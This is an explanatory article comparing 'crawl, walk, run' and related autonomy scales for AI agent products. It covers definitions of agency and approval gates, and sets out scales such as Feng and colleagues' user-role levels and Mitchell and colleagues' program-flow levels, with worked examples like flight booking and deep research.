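# Crawl, walk, run scales: measuring how agentic a software product is and placing real products on them

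## What is a crawl, walk, run scale?

A crawl, walk, run scale sorts software products built on artificial intelligence (AI) into three steps by how much they do without their user, from only making suggestions to completing whole tasks alone. Companies, consultants and journalists use these scales, under various names, to describe how "agentic" a product is, meaning roughly how much it acts for people instead of waiting for them to operate it.

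Suppose a traveller asks three products for a return flight from Boston to Lisbon in the second week of May for less than $900. At the crawl step, the product lists flights and prices, and the traveller picks one and pays on the airline's website. At the walk step, the product selects a flight on the airline's website and fills in the passenger details, then stops at the payment page until the traveller approves. At the run step, the product already has the card details and spending limit, and it buys the ticket and sends the traveller a receipt.

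Under the working definitions, a product at crawl suggests or drafts, and the user carries out every action. At walk, the product carries out actions while the user steers it or approves the consequential ones. At run, the product completes whole tasks from a goal or a trigger, such as an incoming email, and the user monitors it or checks afterwards. In the trip example, the only difference between walk and run is the stop at the payment page. This stop is an approval gate, a point where the product cannot continue until the user permits the next action.

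No standard version of the scale exists. Sean Falconer, who surveyed the wider family of AI product scales for VentureBeat, found that no single standard had won out there either. In July 2026, the software engineer Addy Osmani wrote in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that how people perceive the scale "is still different for everyone".

### Agent, agency, autonomy, capability

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that computer scientists have used the word "agent" in different ways since the 1970s and that leading AI companies still disagree about it. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition emphasizes a language model that directs its own process and tool use. An unsupervised program that follows a fixed script from start to finish fits OpenAI's definition fairly well but hardly fits Anthropic's.

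For rating products, it is enough to define an agent as software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions in some environment, usually in a loop, to reach a goal. The environment might be a web browser or a company's email system. In a loop, the software takes an action, reads the result and uses it to choose the next action. Textbooks often use a wider definition, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, under which anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them is an agent. That definition includes thermostats, so it is too broad for sorting products.

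*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes three further terms that are easy to confuse. Agency is the capacity to act, which in practice depends on the tools and access a product has. Autonomy is the extent to which developers have designed the product to operate without its user's involvement. Capability is how well the product performs tasks, regardless of how much it does on its own.

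For example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency because it can do very little. But its autonomy is high if it runs continuously in the background of an application, processing large volumes of calculations without user supervision. An agent with many tools that regularly stops for its user's feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

The travel products differ in the same way. The one that lists flights can't pay for them. The other two can have the same tools, and therefore the same agency, and differ only in autonomy because one needs approval before it books. The traveller can't tell from this which product finds the best flight, and the one that books alone could easily be the worst of the three at choosing.

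The word "designed" matters in the definition of autonomy because Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a decision that developers make. They show how a developer could use one model and one set of tools to build products with quite different levels of autonomy. Under the working definitions, a crawl, walk, run rating therefore mainly measures autonomy. Agency matters at the bottom of the scale, since a product with no means of acting can only suggest. "Agentic" is a looser word, meaning that something has the properties of an agent to some degree. Lassiter and Bent use five such properties, including autonomy and learning, so "more agentic" is incomplete unless the speaker says which property has increased.

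### From training grounds to cloud bills

The phrase "crawl, walk, run" was an established term in staged training well before anyone applied it to AI agents. The U.S. Army's *Battle Focused Training* (2003), a manual for commanders, describes the method. At the crawl stage, soldiers learn each step of a task in sequence while trainers demonstrate it and supervise the practice. The walk stage adds difficulty, resources and realism. The run stage comes as close as possible to combat conditions. The task and its standard stay the same throughout, but commanders change conditions such as the tempo or the number of people involved. A unit moves up when it meets the Army standard. The U.S. Army's later *Training fact sheet* on battle tasks also sequences events from simple to complex.

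Business writers borrowed the phrase to describe introducing new technology. Shortform's *Crawl-Walk-Run Approach to Tech*, a summary of Jim Collins's management book *Good to Great*, presents it as a rule of thumb that a company should slow down and work out how a technology serves its central purpose before committing to it. *Flaws in the Crawl Walk Run Methodology* describes it as a way of running large projects in stages, and notes that some users, including the public relations firm Edelman in a social media plan, have added a fourth stage, "fly".

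The most precise business version concerns the cost of cloud computing. A maturity model describes, in stages, how far an organisation has taken up a practice or technology. The FinOps Foundation's *FinOps Maturity Model* includes sample targets for each stage. An organisation at crawl should be able to trace at least 50% of its cloud spending to whoever incurred it, rising to 80% at walk and more than 90% at run. The foundation applies the stages to single activities and warns against labelling whole teams with them. Its *FinOps Maturity* (2024) gives the example of a very large company with an experienced team that allocates its costs by a simple, crawl-level method because that method meets its needs.

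A product's level on the scale does not show how well it performs. The metaphor can suggest otherwise because of how it was used before it was applied to AI. In the Army's version, a unit earns each stage by passing a test, and children learn to crawl before they run. But a developer can release a software product at the run level on its first day, with no evidence that it performs well there. Whether a higher level is desirable is a separate question.

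### Plans for organisations and scales for products

When people use "crawl, walk, run" about AI agents today, they often mean a company's progress in adopting them. In Stride's *Strategy First* (2026), for example, the "crawl phase" is the first deliberate stage of adoption. Managers decide what result would justify further investment, set the error rate they will tolerate, run a limited trial, and then scale up, refine or stop. This description doesn't specify how the software behaves, so a company at the crawl stage could be testing a run-level product that completes a workflow of many steps by itself.

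SoluteLabs' *From Pilots to Agents* has a four-stage scale that begins with "Prove (crawl)" and "Pipeline (walk)". The two meanings happen to coincide at the crawl stage, because companies there use AI tools only for drafts and keep a person involved throughout. But the companies set that limit themselves, and the tools SoluteLabs names, such as ChatGPT, may be able to do more.

Other schemes mix the two purposes. Salesforce, a business software company that sells agents, publishes an "Agentic Maturity Model" for chief information officers with levels numbered 0 to 4. Level 0 covers chatbots that follow fixed rules. Level 1 agents retrieve information and recommend actions, and Level 2 agents carry out simple tasks within one area of the business, such as scheduling meetings and sending follow-up emails. Level 3 agents manage workflows across several areas, and at Level 4 agents from different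 systems work together. Between levels, Salesforce advises the company to clean up its data, set up governance and measure the return. Salesforce has also published a four-level version, which adds that the path is not linear and that a company with advanced agents will probably keep its simple ones.

The Salesforce model works poorly for rating products above Level 2, even though each level describes a type of software. Salesforce describes the agents at both Levels 2 and 3 as acting autonomously. From one level to the next, agents work across a wider range of systems and do more complex work, which increases their agency, as defined above, but doesn't necessarily increase their autonomy.

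One journalist's attempt to apply the model shows how imprecise the result can be. In the Fortune newsletter *Agentic AI moves beyond hype*, Goldman (2025) reported on a Salesforce-sponsored conference panel where a Salesforce executive had presented the levels. A vice president of the property company Zillow described AI features in Follow Up Boss, its customer-management software for estate agents. The features began by summarising calls and drafting messages for a person to edit, and over time take on tasks such as booking a tour or sending a pre-approval letter. From this description, Goldman judged that Zillow sounded like "Level 1 edging into Level 2".

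Goldman offered this only as an impression, and it is a reasonable one. But it assigns a level to a company based on one product, and that product has features at more than one level. Drafting a message for a person to edit is crawl on the working definitions. Sending the letter is walk if the estate agent approves it first and run if the software sends it unprompted, and it is unclear from the newsletter which happens. Goldman also placed ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at Level 0, the bottom of the scale, which Salesforce's own text describes as rule-following software with no ability to reason.

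Of the schemes named crawl, walk, run, *Crawl, Walk, Run, Fly* comes closest to rating products. It is an article on AI in large companies that MEXC (2025), a cryptocurrency exchange, reposted in December 2025. The article presents its four phases as stages of an organisation's maturity, but it defines each phase by a kind of software and names products as examples. Nearly all its ratings differ from those based on the working definitions.

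| Product | Working definitions | *Crawl, Walk, Run, Fly* |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sorts incoming email by itself | Run, for one very small task | Crawl |
| Microsoft's Copilot drafting an email on request | Crawl | Walk |
| Support agent that fixes faults but needs approval for important actions | Walk | Run |
| Agents that handle orders from receipt to shipment with minimal human involvement | Run | Fly |

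The lower three rows differ by one step because the schemes start counting at different points. The disagreement about the email classifier is deeper. *Crawl, Walk, Run, Fly* puts it at the bottom because the technology is old and cannot plan. On a scale of autonomy it belongs near the top, like the calculator agent, because it does its one job and nobody has to approve each result. A reader who is told "this product is at walk" has to find out what the writer was grading.

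Product scales without the crawl, walk, run label can be closer to the working definitions than scales with it. tianpan.co's *The Autonomy Dial* (2026) has five levels for individual AI features. At the lowest, a developer must accept each piece of code that the AI suggests. At Level 2, the AI acts but pauses for confirmation before anything irreversible. At Level 3, it acts while a person watches and can override it or undo the result. These three levels are close to crawl, walk and run. The example for Level 2 is a customer service bot that queues a reply and gives a member of staff 30 seconds to change or approve it. It is unclear from the example whether the reply then waits for approval, which would make this an approval gate, or goes out anyway, which would give the staff member only a chance to object.

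### Two ancestors: undersea robots and cars

Engineers drew that distinction decades ago. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces today's autonomy levels to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for the remote control of undersea machines. Sheridan later refined the approach with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. In their version, the computer at Level 3 narrows the options to a few and the human chooses. At Level 5 it acts if the human approves. At Level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts, and at Level 9 it informs the human only if it decides to. The service bot would sit at Level 5 or Level 6, depending on what happens when the 30 seconds run out.

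The other ancestor is SAE J3016, the standard for driving automation, which has six levels from 0 (the human does all the driving) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). As Falconer explains in VentureBeat, each level defines who drives and under what conditions. At Level 2, the human must supervise the whole time. At Level 3, the car drives within stated conditions, such as divided highways in clear weather, and the human must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no human backup within its conditions because it can pull over safely when something goes wrong.

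AI products could borrow the attention to handover in the driving levels. Saying that a travel product "books flights by itself" leaves out what happens if the fare rises above $900 halfway through the purchase, and whether the traveller has to be available at that moment. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, contrasts driving with AI agents because organisations are deploying agents with very different degrees of autonomy and have no common vocabulary for the differences. The scale by Feng and colleagues builds on the human side and names its five levels after the user's role, from operator to observer. The driving conditions are harder to carry over, because a highway in clear weather is easy to specify but the websites an agent browses can change overnight.

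### Why levels do not average

All these scales are ordinal, so their levels have an order but the distances between them have no meaning. Run involves more autonomy than walk, and walk more than crawl, but the definitions don't specify how much more. In the FinOps Foundation's sample targets, for example, the share of spending an organisation can trace rises by 30 percentage points from crawl to walk and by little more than 10 from walk to run. The targets for the share of predictable usage that discounts should cover are 60%, 70% and 80%, so the two steps are equal.

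The levels of a crawl, walk, run scale have an order but no set numerical values, so averaging them can mislead. Suppose one company has two products at walk, and another has one at crawl and one at run. If the levels are scored 1, 2 and 3, both companies average 2, which makes the second look like a maker of walk products although it has none. Scores of 1, 2 and 10 keep the same order but give averages of 2 and 5.5, which puts the second company ahead. Scores of 1, 9 and 10 give averages of 9 and 5.5, which puts the first ahead. The ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of scores, so it doesn't show which company's products are more agentic.

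Decimal scores are also suspect. The FinOps Foundation cautions organisations against buying an AI tool they cannot use just because it lifts an assessment score from 2.0 to 2.2. Its objection is that the purchase brings no benefit, but a gain of 0.2 also has no defined size on a scale of three ordered stages.

Averages can also hide the one score that matters. Liu and colleagues rate an agent's risk from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy and how easily people can reverse its actions. An agent that scores 3 on one dimension and 1 on the other eleven averages about 1.17, which looks low. To guard against this, they rate any agent with a single 3 as high risk. They also use an average of 1.5 as a threshold between low and medium risk, but this is redundant, because no agent can average 1.5 without scoring at least 2 on something, and their rules already rate an agent with a single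 2 as at least medium risk. The highest score therefore determines the risk level, and finding it requires only the order of the levels. Counts don't depend on the numbers assigned to the levels either, so "one product at crawl, one at run" describes the second company accurately whatever numbers are chosen.

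## What separates a product that assists from one that acts on a user's behalf?

A count such as "one product at crawl, one at run" is only useful if people agree on where crawl ends. Under the working definitions, crawl ends when the product starts to carry out actions itself. Software companies usually call products past that point "agents" and say they act "on your behalf", but they disagree about what qualifies a product for that description.

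### Competing definitions of "agent"

Software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Tools are functions, such as a web search or a file edit, that the model can request and the surrounding software then runs. The goal gives the loop a stopping point. Willison considered adding that a user must set the goal, but left this out because in some products one model sets goals for others. He had avoided the word "agent" for years. When he asked people on Twitter what it meant, he collected 211 definitions and sorted them into 13 groups with the help of an AI model.

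Willison's *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”* quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, describing agents as "AI systems that can do work for you independently" at the January 2025 launch of Operator, a product that controls a web browser. Altman added: "You give them a task and they go off and do it." But Operator often asked its user to confirm before it continued, and in the demonstration OpenAI's staff took over the browser to enter the card details for a purchase.

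A program that asks permission before every file edit still satisfies Willison's definition, which is about how engineers build the software, but it fits Altman's poorly because his is about what the user no longer has to do.

Willison calls OpenAI the biggest source of confusion about the word "agent" that he knows of. Besides Altman's phrase, OpenAI has "ChatGPT agent", a browser automation feature, and the Agents SDK, a developer kit where the meaning is much closer to tools in a loop. Slashdot's *'No One Knows What the Hell an AI Agent Is'*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that an OpenAI blog post defined agents as "automated systems that can independently accomplish tasks", while the company's developer documentation described them as "LLMs equipped with instructions and tools". A model that looks up one fact and then waits for the next question fits the second definition,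 but it accomplishes very little independently.

Some people expect much more of an agent. In an October 2025 interview that Willison quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said to think of an agent almost as an employee or an intern, and judged that the products of the time did not yet work as one. This definition depends on how capable a product is, so it doesn't help separate assisting from acting. Willison dislikes the comparison with staff because software, unlike a person, cannot take responsibility for a decision.

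### Five possible dividing lines

These definitions each combine several tests, which are easier to judge one at a time.

The most obvious difference is who carries out the action. OpenAI's *Building agents*, a guide for developers, doesn't really count a system that only answers questions as an agent, but does count one that connects to other systems and takes action on the user's input. It is harder to decide what counts as an action. Feng and colleagues include fetching information from a website, so by that standard any chatbot that searches the web is acting for its user. Baker (2026), in *That's Not Agentic*, a post for the software company Tessl, accepts a similar conclusion and classes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as agents because they can decide to use tools. OpenAI's own usage varies too. The first code sample in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* is a "Weather agent"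 whose only tool looks up the weather.

Another possible distinction is who chooses the next step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses this to separate agents, where the model directs the process, from what it calls workflows, where models do some of the work but developers have written the sequence of steps in advance. OpenAI agrees in part, since it doesn't count simple chatbots or other applications in which the model doesn't control the workflow as agents.

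Baker illustrates the test with two nearly identical programs. In one, a model extracts themes from a user's feedback, ordinary code keeps the top three, and the model writes a short summary of them. The program follows the same steps whatever the model writes, so Baker does not consider it agentic. In the other, the model's output also determines whether the program saves a note about the user's taste. Baker considers this program agentic because the model controls that single yes-or-no decision. It would not meet Willison's definition, because nothing loops. Anthropic calls workflows "agentic systems" but does not classify them as agents.

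Whether software chooses its own steps matters to engineers because fixed sequences are more predictable. It matters less to users, who often can't see how the software made the choice. It is also a poor guide to the consequences of the software's actions. A mistake by a fixed script that pays invoices would cost its owner more than a mistake by Baker's second program, which decides whether to save a note.

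One test is whether the product changes anything outside the conversation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of AI agents published between 1995 and 2024 and found that all of them involve some effect on an environment. They call this property efficacy and hold that something without it is not an agent. They contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. OpenAI similarly distinguishes "data" tools, which retrieve information by, for example, searching the web or reading a PDF, from "action" tools, which do things such as sending emails or updating customer records. If only the use of "action" tools counts as acting, a chatbot that runs a search isn't yet acting for its user.

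The boundary of "outside" is hard to draw. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call an environment "mediated" when software affects the world only through people who act on its output. The adviser that recommends trades works in such an environment, but if its clients follow every recommendation, it could move as much money as the one that trades directly. An online purchase fits none of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's three environments, because it is not simulated, needs no human intermediary and doesn't involve handling physical objects. They also include "observation only" as a level for AI agents, although they say that an agent must be able to influence something.

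An older way to draw the line is by who starts the work. In a 1984 interview in Willison's collection, Steve Jobs called the computers of the day "responders" and predicted that the next stage would be agents that anticipate what people want. But a product can take the initiative in small ways. Even at L1, the lowest of Feng and colleagues' levels, a product may suggest search queries unprompted when the user opens a browser. Conversely, Anthropic describes agents as starting from a user's command or a discussion with the user. A travel product that buys a ticket on request does more on its user's behalf than one that displays fares without being asked.

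The remaining test, whether the user can undo the result, is useful for judging risk but would make a poor dividing line. OpenAI advises developers to rate the risk of each tool as low, medium or high, based on factors such as reversibility, write access, account permissions and financial impact. A high rating might make the agent pause for a check. In a 2026 study of how people use agents, Anthropic defined an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. According to a summary of the results by the software company Cosmic, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If acting on a user's behalf required an irreversible result, more than 99% of what those agents did would count as assistance. A coding agent that rewrote 50 files would still count as assisting if the programmer had kept the old versions.

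### How the AI Agent Index chose its products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) combines several of these tests. It documents 30 prominent products selected from 95 candidates. To be included, a product had to meet four criteria for agency, which draw on work by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, among others.

| Criterion | What the product must do | Working threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Make consequential decisions without continuous user input | At least "intermediate" autonomy: performs most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions |
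| Goal complexity | Pursue a high-level objective by breaking it into smaller goals | Can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself, without step-by-step instructions |
| Environmental interaction | Change its environment directly, beyond conversing with users | Has write access to a computer and can choose its tools |
| Generality | Handle a range of related tasks | Can cope with under-specified instructions and adapt to new tasks |

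The threshold of three tool calls is the easiest to check, but it is low. A chatbot that runs three searches to answer one question would meet it, though that task is much narrower than "make money", the researchers' example of a high-level objective. Generality has no numeric threshold, so raters have to judge how vague an instruction the product should be able to handle.

The autonomy threshold can be read in two ways. Staufer and colleagues take its wording from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel and equate it with L2 on Feng and colleagues' scale. At L2, the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time. This sounds less independent than software that performs most tasks itself, so a borderline product could meet the threshold under only one reading.

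Write access most clearly separates acting from assisting. Consistent with this, the researchers distinguish browser agents from chat products that can search the web, because those chat products mostly retrieve and summarise information.

Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and did not run experiments, although they tried demos where they could. Their judgement of whether a product can "reliably" make three tool calls therefore depends largely on what its developer has published. A product can be an agent and still be absent from the Index, because they also required evidence of impact, such as a developer worth at least $1 billion, and left out specialised products, including GitHub Copilot, which they regarded as a coding-only tool. They say they are not proposing a new definition of agency.

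### Five hard cases

Whether an ordinary product counts as assisting a user or acting on the user's behalf can depend on the test chosen. Code completion, for example, suggests a line as a programmer types and inserts it if the programmer presses a key.

Another is a research mode that works alone for a long time but only reads. *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, February 2025) announced one for ChatGPT. The user asks a question, and the product searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes, changing direction in response to what it finds, then returns a report with citations. OpenAI called it an agent that can "do work for you independently", which is Altman's wording, but the same announcement contrasts it with Operator, "which can take real-world action".

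The other three cases are simpler. A scheduled subscription orders cat food every month and charges the customer's card. When a customer's email arrives, a fixed workflow has a model summarize it in one line, then uses ordinary code to file the summary in a database and alert a manager. In the last case, a user asks for a draft email, reads it and sends it with one click.

| Case | Who carries out the action? | Who chooses the next step? | What changes outside the conversation? | Who or what starts the work? | Can the user undo it? |
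|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | The user, by accepting | The user | Nothing until the user accepts | The product, as the user types | Yes, immediately |
| Research mode | The product, if reading counts | The model | Nothing | The user | There is nothing to undo |
| Scheduled subscription | The software | Nobody; the schedule is fixed | A payment and a delivery | A timer | Often, by cancelling or returning the goods |
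| Fixed workflow | The software | Nobody; the code is fixed | A database entry and an alert | An incoming email | The entry, but not the alert |
| One-click email | The user, by clicking | The user | An email, once the user clicks | The user | Usually not |

Two of the tests classify three of the five cases in opposite ways. If the test is whether a model chooses the next step, research mode is the only one that acts on its user's behalf. If the test is whether the product changes something outside the conversation, research mode only assists, while the subscription and the workflow both act.

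The tests of initiative and reversibility give odder results. Code completion starts unprompted, so a test of who starts the work would group it with the subscription, even though it can't change a line until the programmer presses a key. A test of whether an action can be undone would make the one-click email one of the clearest examples of a product acting for its user, even though the user sent it.

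None of the five meets all the Index's agency criteria. Code completion and the one-click email fall short on autonomy because the user makes every decision. Research mode easily passes on autonomy, where Staufer and colleagues give it L3 to L5, and it can make far more than three tool calls, but it falls short on write access. It can run code to draw graphs, which a lenient rater might count as writing to a computer, but this is hardly the "substantial changes" to the environment that the criterion is meant to capture. The subscription and the workflow can't choose tools or adapt to new tasks. The Index does include platforms on which businesses build workflows, but it assesses the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up on each platform.

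These results are reasonable for a list of highly agentic products. But the criteria are too strict for deciding whether a product acts on someone's behalf, because they exclude a subscription that buys cat food every month, which plainly acts on the customer's behalf.

The one-click email is the hardest to separate from its neighbours, because the click looks just like the approval that the walk-level travel product needs before it pays for a flight. Feng and colleagues have approvals near both ends of their scale: L1 products wait for approval before they execute anything they suggest, and L4 products ask the user to sign off on consequential actions. The distinction therefore depends on the work around the button. Someone who asks for a draft, reads it and presses "send" has decided to send an email and used a mail program to do it, as people did before AI. But if a sales product works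 through a list of customers, decides which of them need a reply, and stops with each message ready to go, sending is a step in the product's own task and the button is an approval gate.

### The line that best fits the phrase

A product acts on a user's behalf when it, rather than the user, takes a step that changes something outside the conversation. Sending an email or buying a ticket counts, but reading a web page doesn't.

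The restriction matches how people use the phrase "on someone's behalf" elsewhere. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare AI agents with the legal idea of agency, in which one party acts for another, as a lawyer does for a client. A lawyer who researches a case and gives advice is working for the client, but the client can still ignore the advice. When the lawyer files a claim, the client's position towards other people changes, even though the client did not file it personally. A product that buys a ticket changes its user's position in the same way.

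There is also a practical reason to draw the line here. Lassiter and Bent describe research by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which people were unsure what agents could do and some misunderstood when they needed to take over. Some hesitated to type a request because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go, which Shome and colleagues call "prompt gambling". Knowing whether a product can send, buy or delete things would probably help such users more than knowing whether a model or a script chooses its steps.

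A product that only writes research reports doesn't act on the user's behalf, even though its reports can have large effects. A shopper who buys the wrong car because of a faulty report loses money, just like one whose software bought it, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's mediated environments allow for such effects. But a faulty newspaper review can lead to the same loss, and nobody would say that the newspaper had bought the car on the reader's behalf.

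Under this distinction, a product can be an agent without acting on its user's behalf, as deep research is by Willison's definition. The subscription acts for its customer every month but isn't an agent, and it doesn't belong on a crawl, walk, run scale because it contains no AI. The fixed workflow belongs at run because an incoming email triggers it and nobody approves the result.

Research mode is still hard to place because its report is only a suggestion, which fits crawl, but it completes the whole research task alone, which fits run. Whichever step a rater chooses, they should note that the product reads without changing anything.

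That description may not hold for every setting. Since February 2026, OpenAI has let users connect deep research to other apps as sources. If such a connection let it edit records as well as read them, deep research would be acting on the user's behalf. Users can also run deep research in ChatGPT's agent mode, which can operate websites, for example by filling in forms, as well as read them.

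## How do the main scales define their levels?

A product is past crawl if it changes anything outside the conversation, but that test doesn't show how far past crawl it is. Researchers have built several scales to measure this, most with five or six levels. The scales are numbered similarly but measure different things, so one product can be at the second level of one scale and near the top of another.

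Lassiter and Bent sort autonomy scales into three groups by whether the levels describe the agent's tasks, the agent's role or the user's role. Two other scales don't fit these groups well. One describes the program's structure, and the other depends partly on whether the agent can tell when to hand over to a person.

### The user's role

Feng and colleagues define their five levels by the user's role when interacting with the agent. They illustrate every level with the same agent and the same request, changing only how the user and the agent divide the work. The agent shares a computer with the user and can operate ordinary programs, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

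At L1, the user is an operator. The user breaks the request into steps and decides to read some reports before looking at any data. The agent stays in the background and suggests search queries when the user opens a search engine. It summarises a report when the user clicks a button and looks up related literature when the user highlights a concept. When the user later opens a code editor to chart a dataset, the agent suggests code completions.

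At L2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly before dividing up the work. The agent reads and summarises reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses the data, and both add their findings to a shared document. When the agent hits a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. If the agent starts inventing references or repeating the same search, the user can take over its part of the work.

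At L3, the user is a consultant. For example, the agent plans a literature review, a set of research questions and a search for data to answer them. The user asks to see the questions before the agent looks for data, so the agent rewrites the plan. During the work, the agent asks the user which areas of the literature to explore further and whether its references are reliable. The user can comment on the draft or pause the agent to request changes.

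At L4, the user is an approver. Before the work starts, the user can list actions that need approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent shows its plan but doesn't wait for comments. It skips articles it can't open, chooses its own datasets and returns to the user only when it needs a password or an access key for an analysis tool. If the user has no key, it changes the analysis to avoid the tool. Before writing the report, it asks the user to confirm a casual format with bullet points and offers alternatives if the user refuses.

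At L5, the user is an observer. The agent turns the original request into a finished report with code and charts, changing its plan whenever it meets an obstacle.

| Level (user's role) | Who plans? | Who executes? | When does the agent stop for the user? | What control does the user keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (operator) | The user | The user, with the agent's help on request | Before any action the user hasn't requested or approved | Control of the whole workflow |
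| L2 (collaborator) | Both | Both | When it is blocked or a task changes hands | Editing the agent's work and taking it over at any time |
| L3 (consultant) | The agent, with the user's comments | Mostly the agent | When it needs expertise or preferences, or is blocked | Pausing the agent and requesting changes |
| L4 (approver) | The agent | The agent | When it is blocked or an action needs approval | Approving or refusing, and setting conditions for approval in advance |
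| L5 (observer) | The agent | The agent | Never | Reading the activity log and switching the agent off |

In this scheme, the user is whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. If a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent, the chatbot is the specialist's user. If the specialist consults the chatbot throughout, it could count as L3 even if no person sees the exchange. To judge how much people are involved in a product built from several agents, a rater has to look at the agent that deals with a person as well as the ones behind it.

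The role names can also cause confusion. Lassiter and Bent reproduce an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues in which the names describe the AI's role, and "consultant" and "collaborator" come in the opposite order. The AI is a "consultant" at the second level, where it does substantial work but only when a person calls on it, and a "collaborator" at the third. A "consultant-level" agent therefore waits for requests on this scale but leads most of the work on the other.

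### What changes at L3, L4 and L5

Moving from L2 to L3 removes the user's ability to take over directly. An L2 user who finds an invented reference can delete it, but an L3 user has to ask the agent to remove it. Raters therefore have something fairly concrete to check, although Feng and colleagues say only that there "may be" no mechanism for taking control at L3. The boundary can also depend on where the agent keeps its work. If the agent writes an ordinary document on a shared computer, the user can probably edit it, whatever role the developer intended the user to have.

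The user's role changes from consultant at L3 to approver at L4. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with the format of the report. An L3 agent may ask which format the user wants, while an L4 agent picks one and asks only for confirmation. An approver can reject a bad choice but has less influence over which choices the agent proposes. To tell the two levels apart, a rater has to look at what the agent asks rather than how often it asks, because an L4 user who requires approval for every website login might hear from the agent more often than an L3 user does.

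L4 also depends on the agent, or its developer, correctly identifying which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem. If an agent treats a $2,000 deposit as routine, its user never gets the chance to refuse, even though the product has an approval feature.

At L5, the user can watch the agent and switch it off but cannot give it any other input. When the agent meets an obstacle, it tries again or finds another route. This is stricter than the everyday idea of a product that works alone. If the run-level travel product bought a ticket without asking but contacted the traveller when the bank declined the card, it would be L4, because it still asks its user for help when it is blocked. To be L5, it would have to solve the problem itself or give up on that flight, and the traveller could not redirect it.

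Each of these levels combines when the agent turns to the user with what the user can do without being asked. These usually change together, but a developer can set them separately. A browser agent might ask only for approval of purchases, which suggests L4, while letting the user take the mouse at any moment, which suggests L2. The definitions don't specify which feature should decide the level. Feng and colleagues propose a test based on how much help an agent needs to succeed, but a product can give users more control than the agent needs them to use.

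Other researchers have nevertheless found the levels useful. Liu and colleagues use them to measure autonomy in their risk framework, with stricter governance at higher levels. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which concerns regulated industries, adapts them to describe how people and agents share control, review and responsibility. It adds a separate five-level scale for agency, which includes reversibility. A product's autonomy determines whether a person must approve the deletion of a file, but whether the file can be recovered depends on the deletion itself, not on who authorised it.

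### The model's control over the program

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much of a program's flow the model controls. Program flow is the order in which a program runs its instructions, including any choices between them.

| Level | What the model does | What people control | What the system controls |
|---|---|---|---|
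| Simple processor | Produces output that doesn't affect the program's flow | Everything | Nothing |
| Router | Determines which of several prepared paths the program follows | How functions work | When they run |
| Tool call | Determines how the program executes a function | Which functions run | How they run |
| Multi-step agent | Controls whether the program continues and what it does next | Which functions exist | Which functions run, when and how |
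| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | Nothing | Everything |

Baker's two programs from the debate over the word "agent" fall at the lowest two levels. The one that always follows the same steps is a simple processor, and the one in which the model determines whether to save a note is a router. An agent by Willison's definition, which runs tools in a loop, is a multi-step agent. The tool call level is less clear, because the model chooses the tool in Mitchell and colleagues' example code, but people control which functions run according to their table.

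The "people" in this scale are mainly the developers. *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), an earlier version from Hugging Face, where Mitchell and colleagues worked, names "the developer" at every level. The scale doesn't mention the person using the product, so requiring that person's approval doesn't change the rating. The travel product that stops at the payment page and the one that pays by itself can both be multi-step agents, and their code may differ only in that stop.

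Mitchell and colleagues say that higher levels correspond to less user input and less code written by developers. The connection with developers' code follows from their definitions. The connection with user input is at most a tendency, since Feng and colleagues' research agent can need anything from constant direction to none with the same model and tools. The fixed workflow that summarises incoming emails is also an exception, because it is a simple processor, the lowest level on this scale, yet nobody approves anything it does.

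The top level has two possible meanings. In the table, a fully autonomous agent is one in which the model creates and executes new code. In the text, it must be able to do so "beyond predefined constraints". Many agents write code only to use tools. Hugging Face's *What are agents?* explains that a model can express each step as a short piece of code, which makes it easier to combine several actions. OpenAI's deep research, which can run code to draw graphs, would reach the top level under the table's wording although it only reads and reports. The text's wording would probably exclude it, because it runs that code within limits OpenAI has set. This narrower meaning is also closer to Mitchell and colleagues' concern that an agent free to write and run any code could override human control.

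The number of levels depends partly on how a scale is presented. A closely related table in the programmers' guide has six rows but only four ratings, from zero to three stars. A tool call and a multi-step agent both get two stars in that table, but Mitchell and colleagues put them at different levels.

The scale is more useful for learning what a developer can rule out in advance. At the first four levels, the developer controls the code the agent can use and can block all communication with third parties, for example. Once the model writes its own code, it may create a security breach that the developer didn't foresee. A scale based on the user's role would miss this difference between two products that ask for approval equally often.

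### Driving levels for general software

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure autonomy by how much a system can do without direction from its principal, the person or group in charge of it, or sometimes another AI system. They adapt the levels from driving automation and treat autonomy as one of four dimensions in a profile of an agent.

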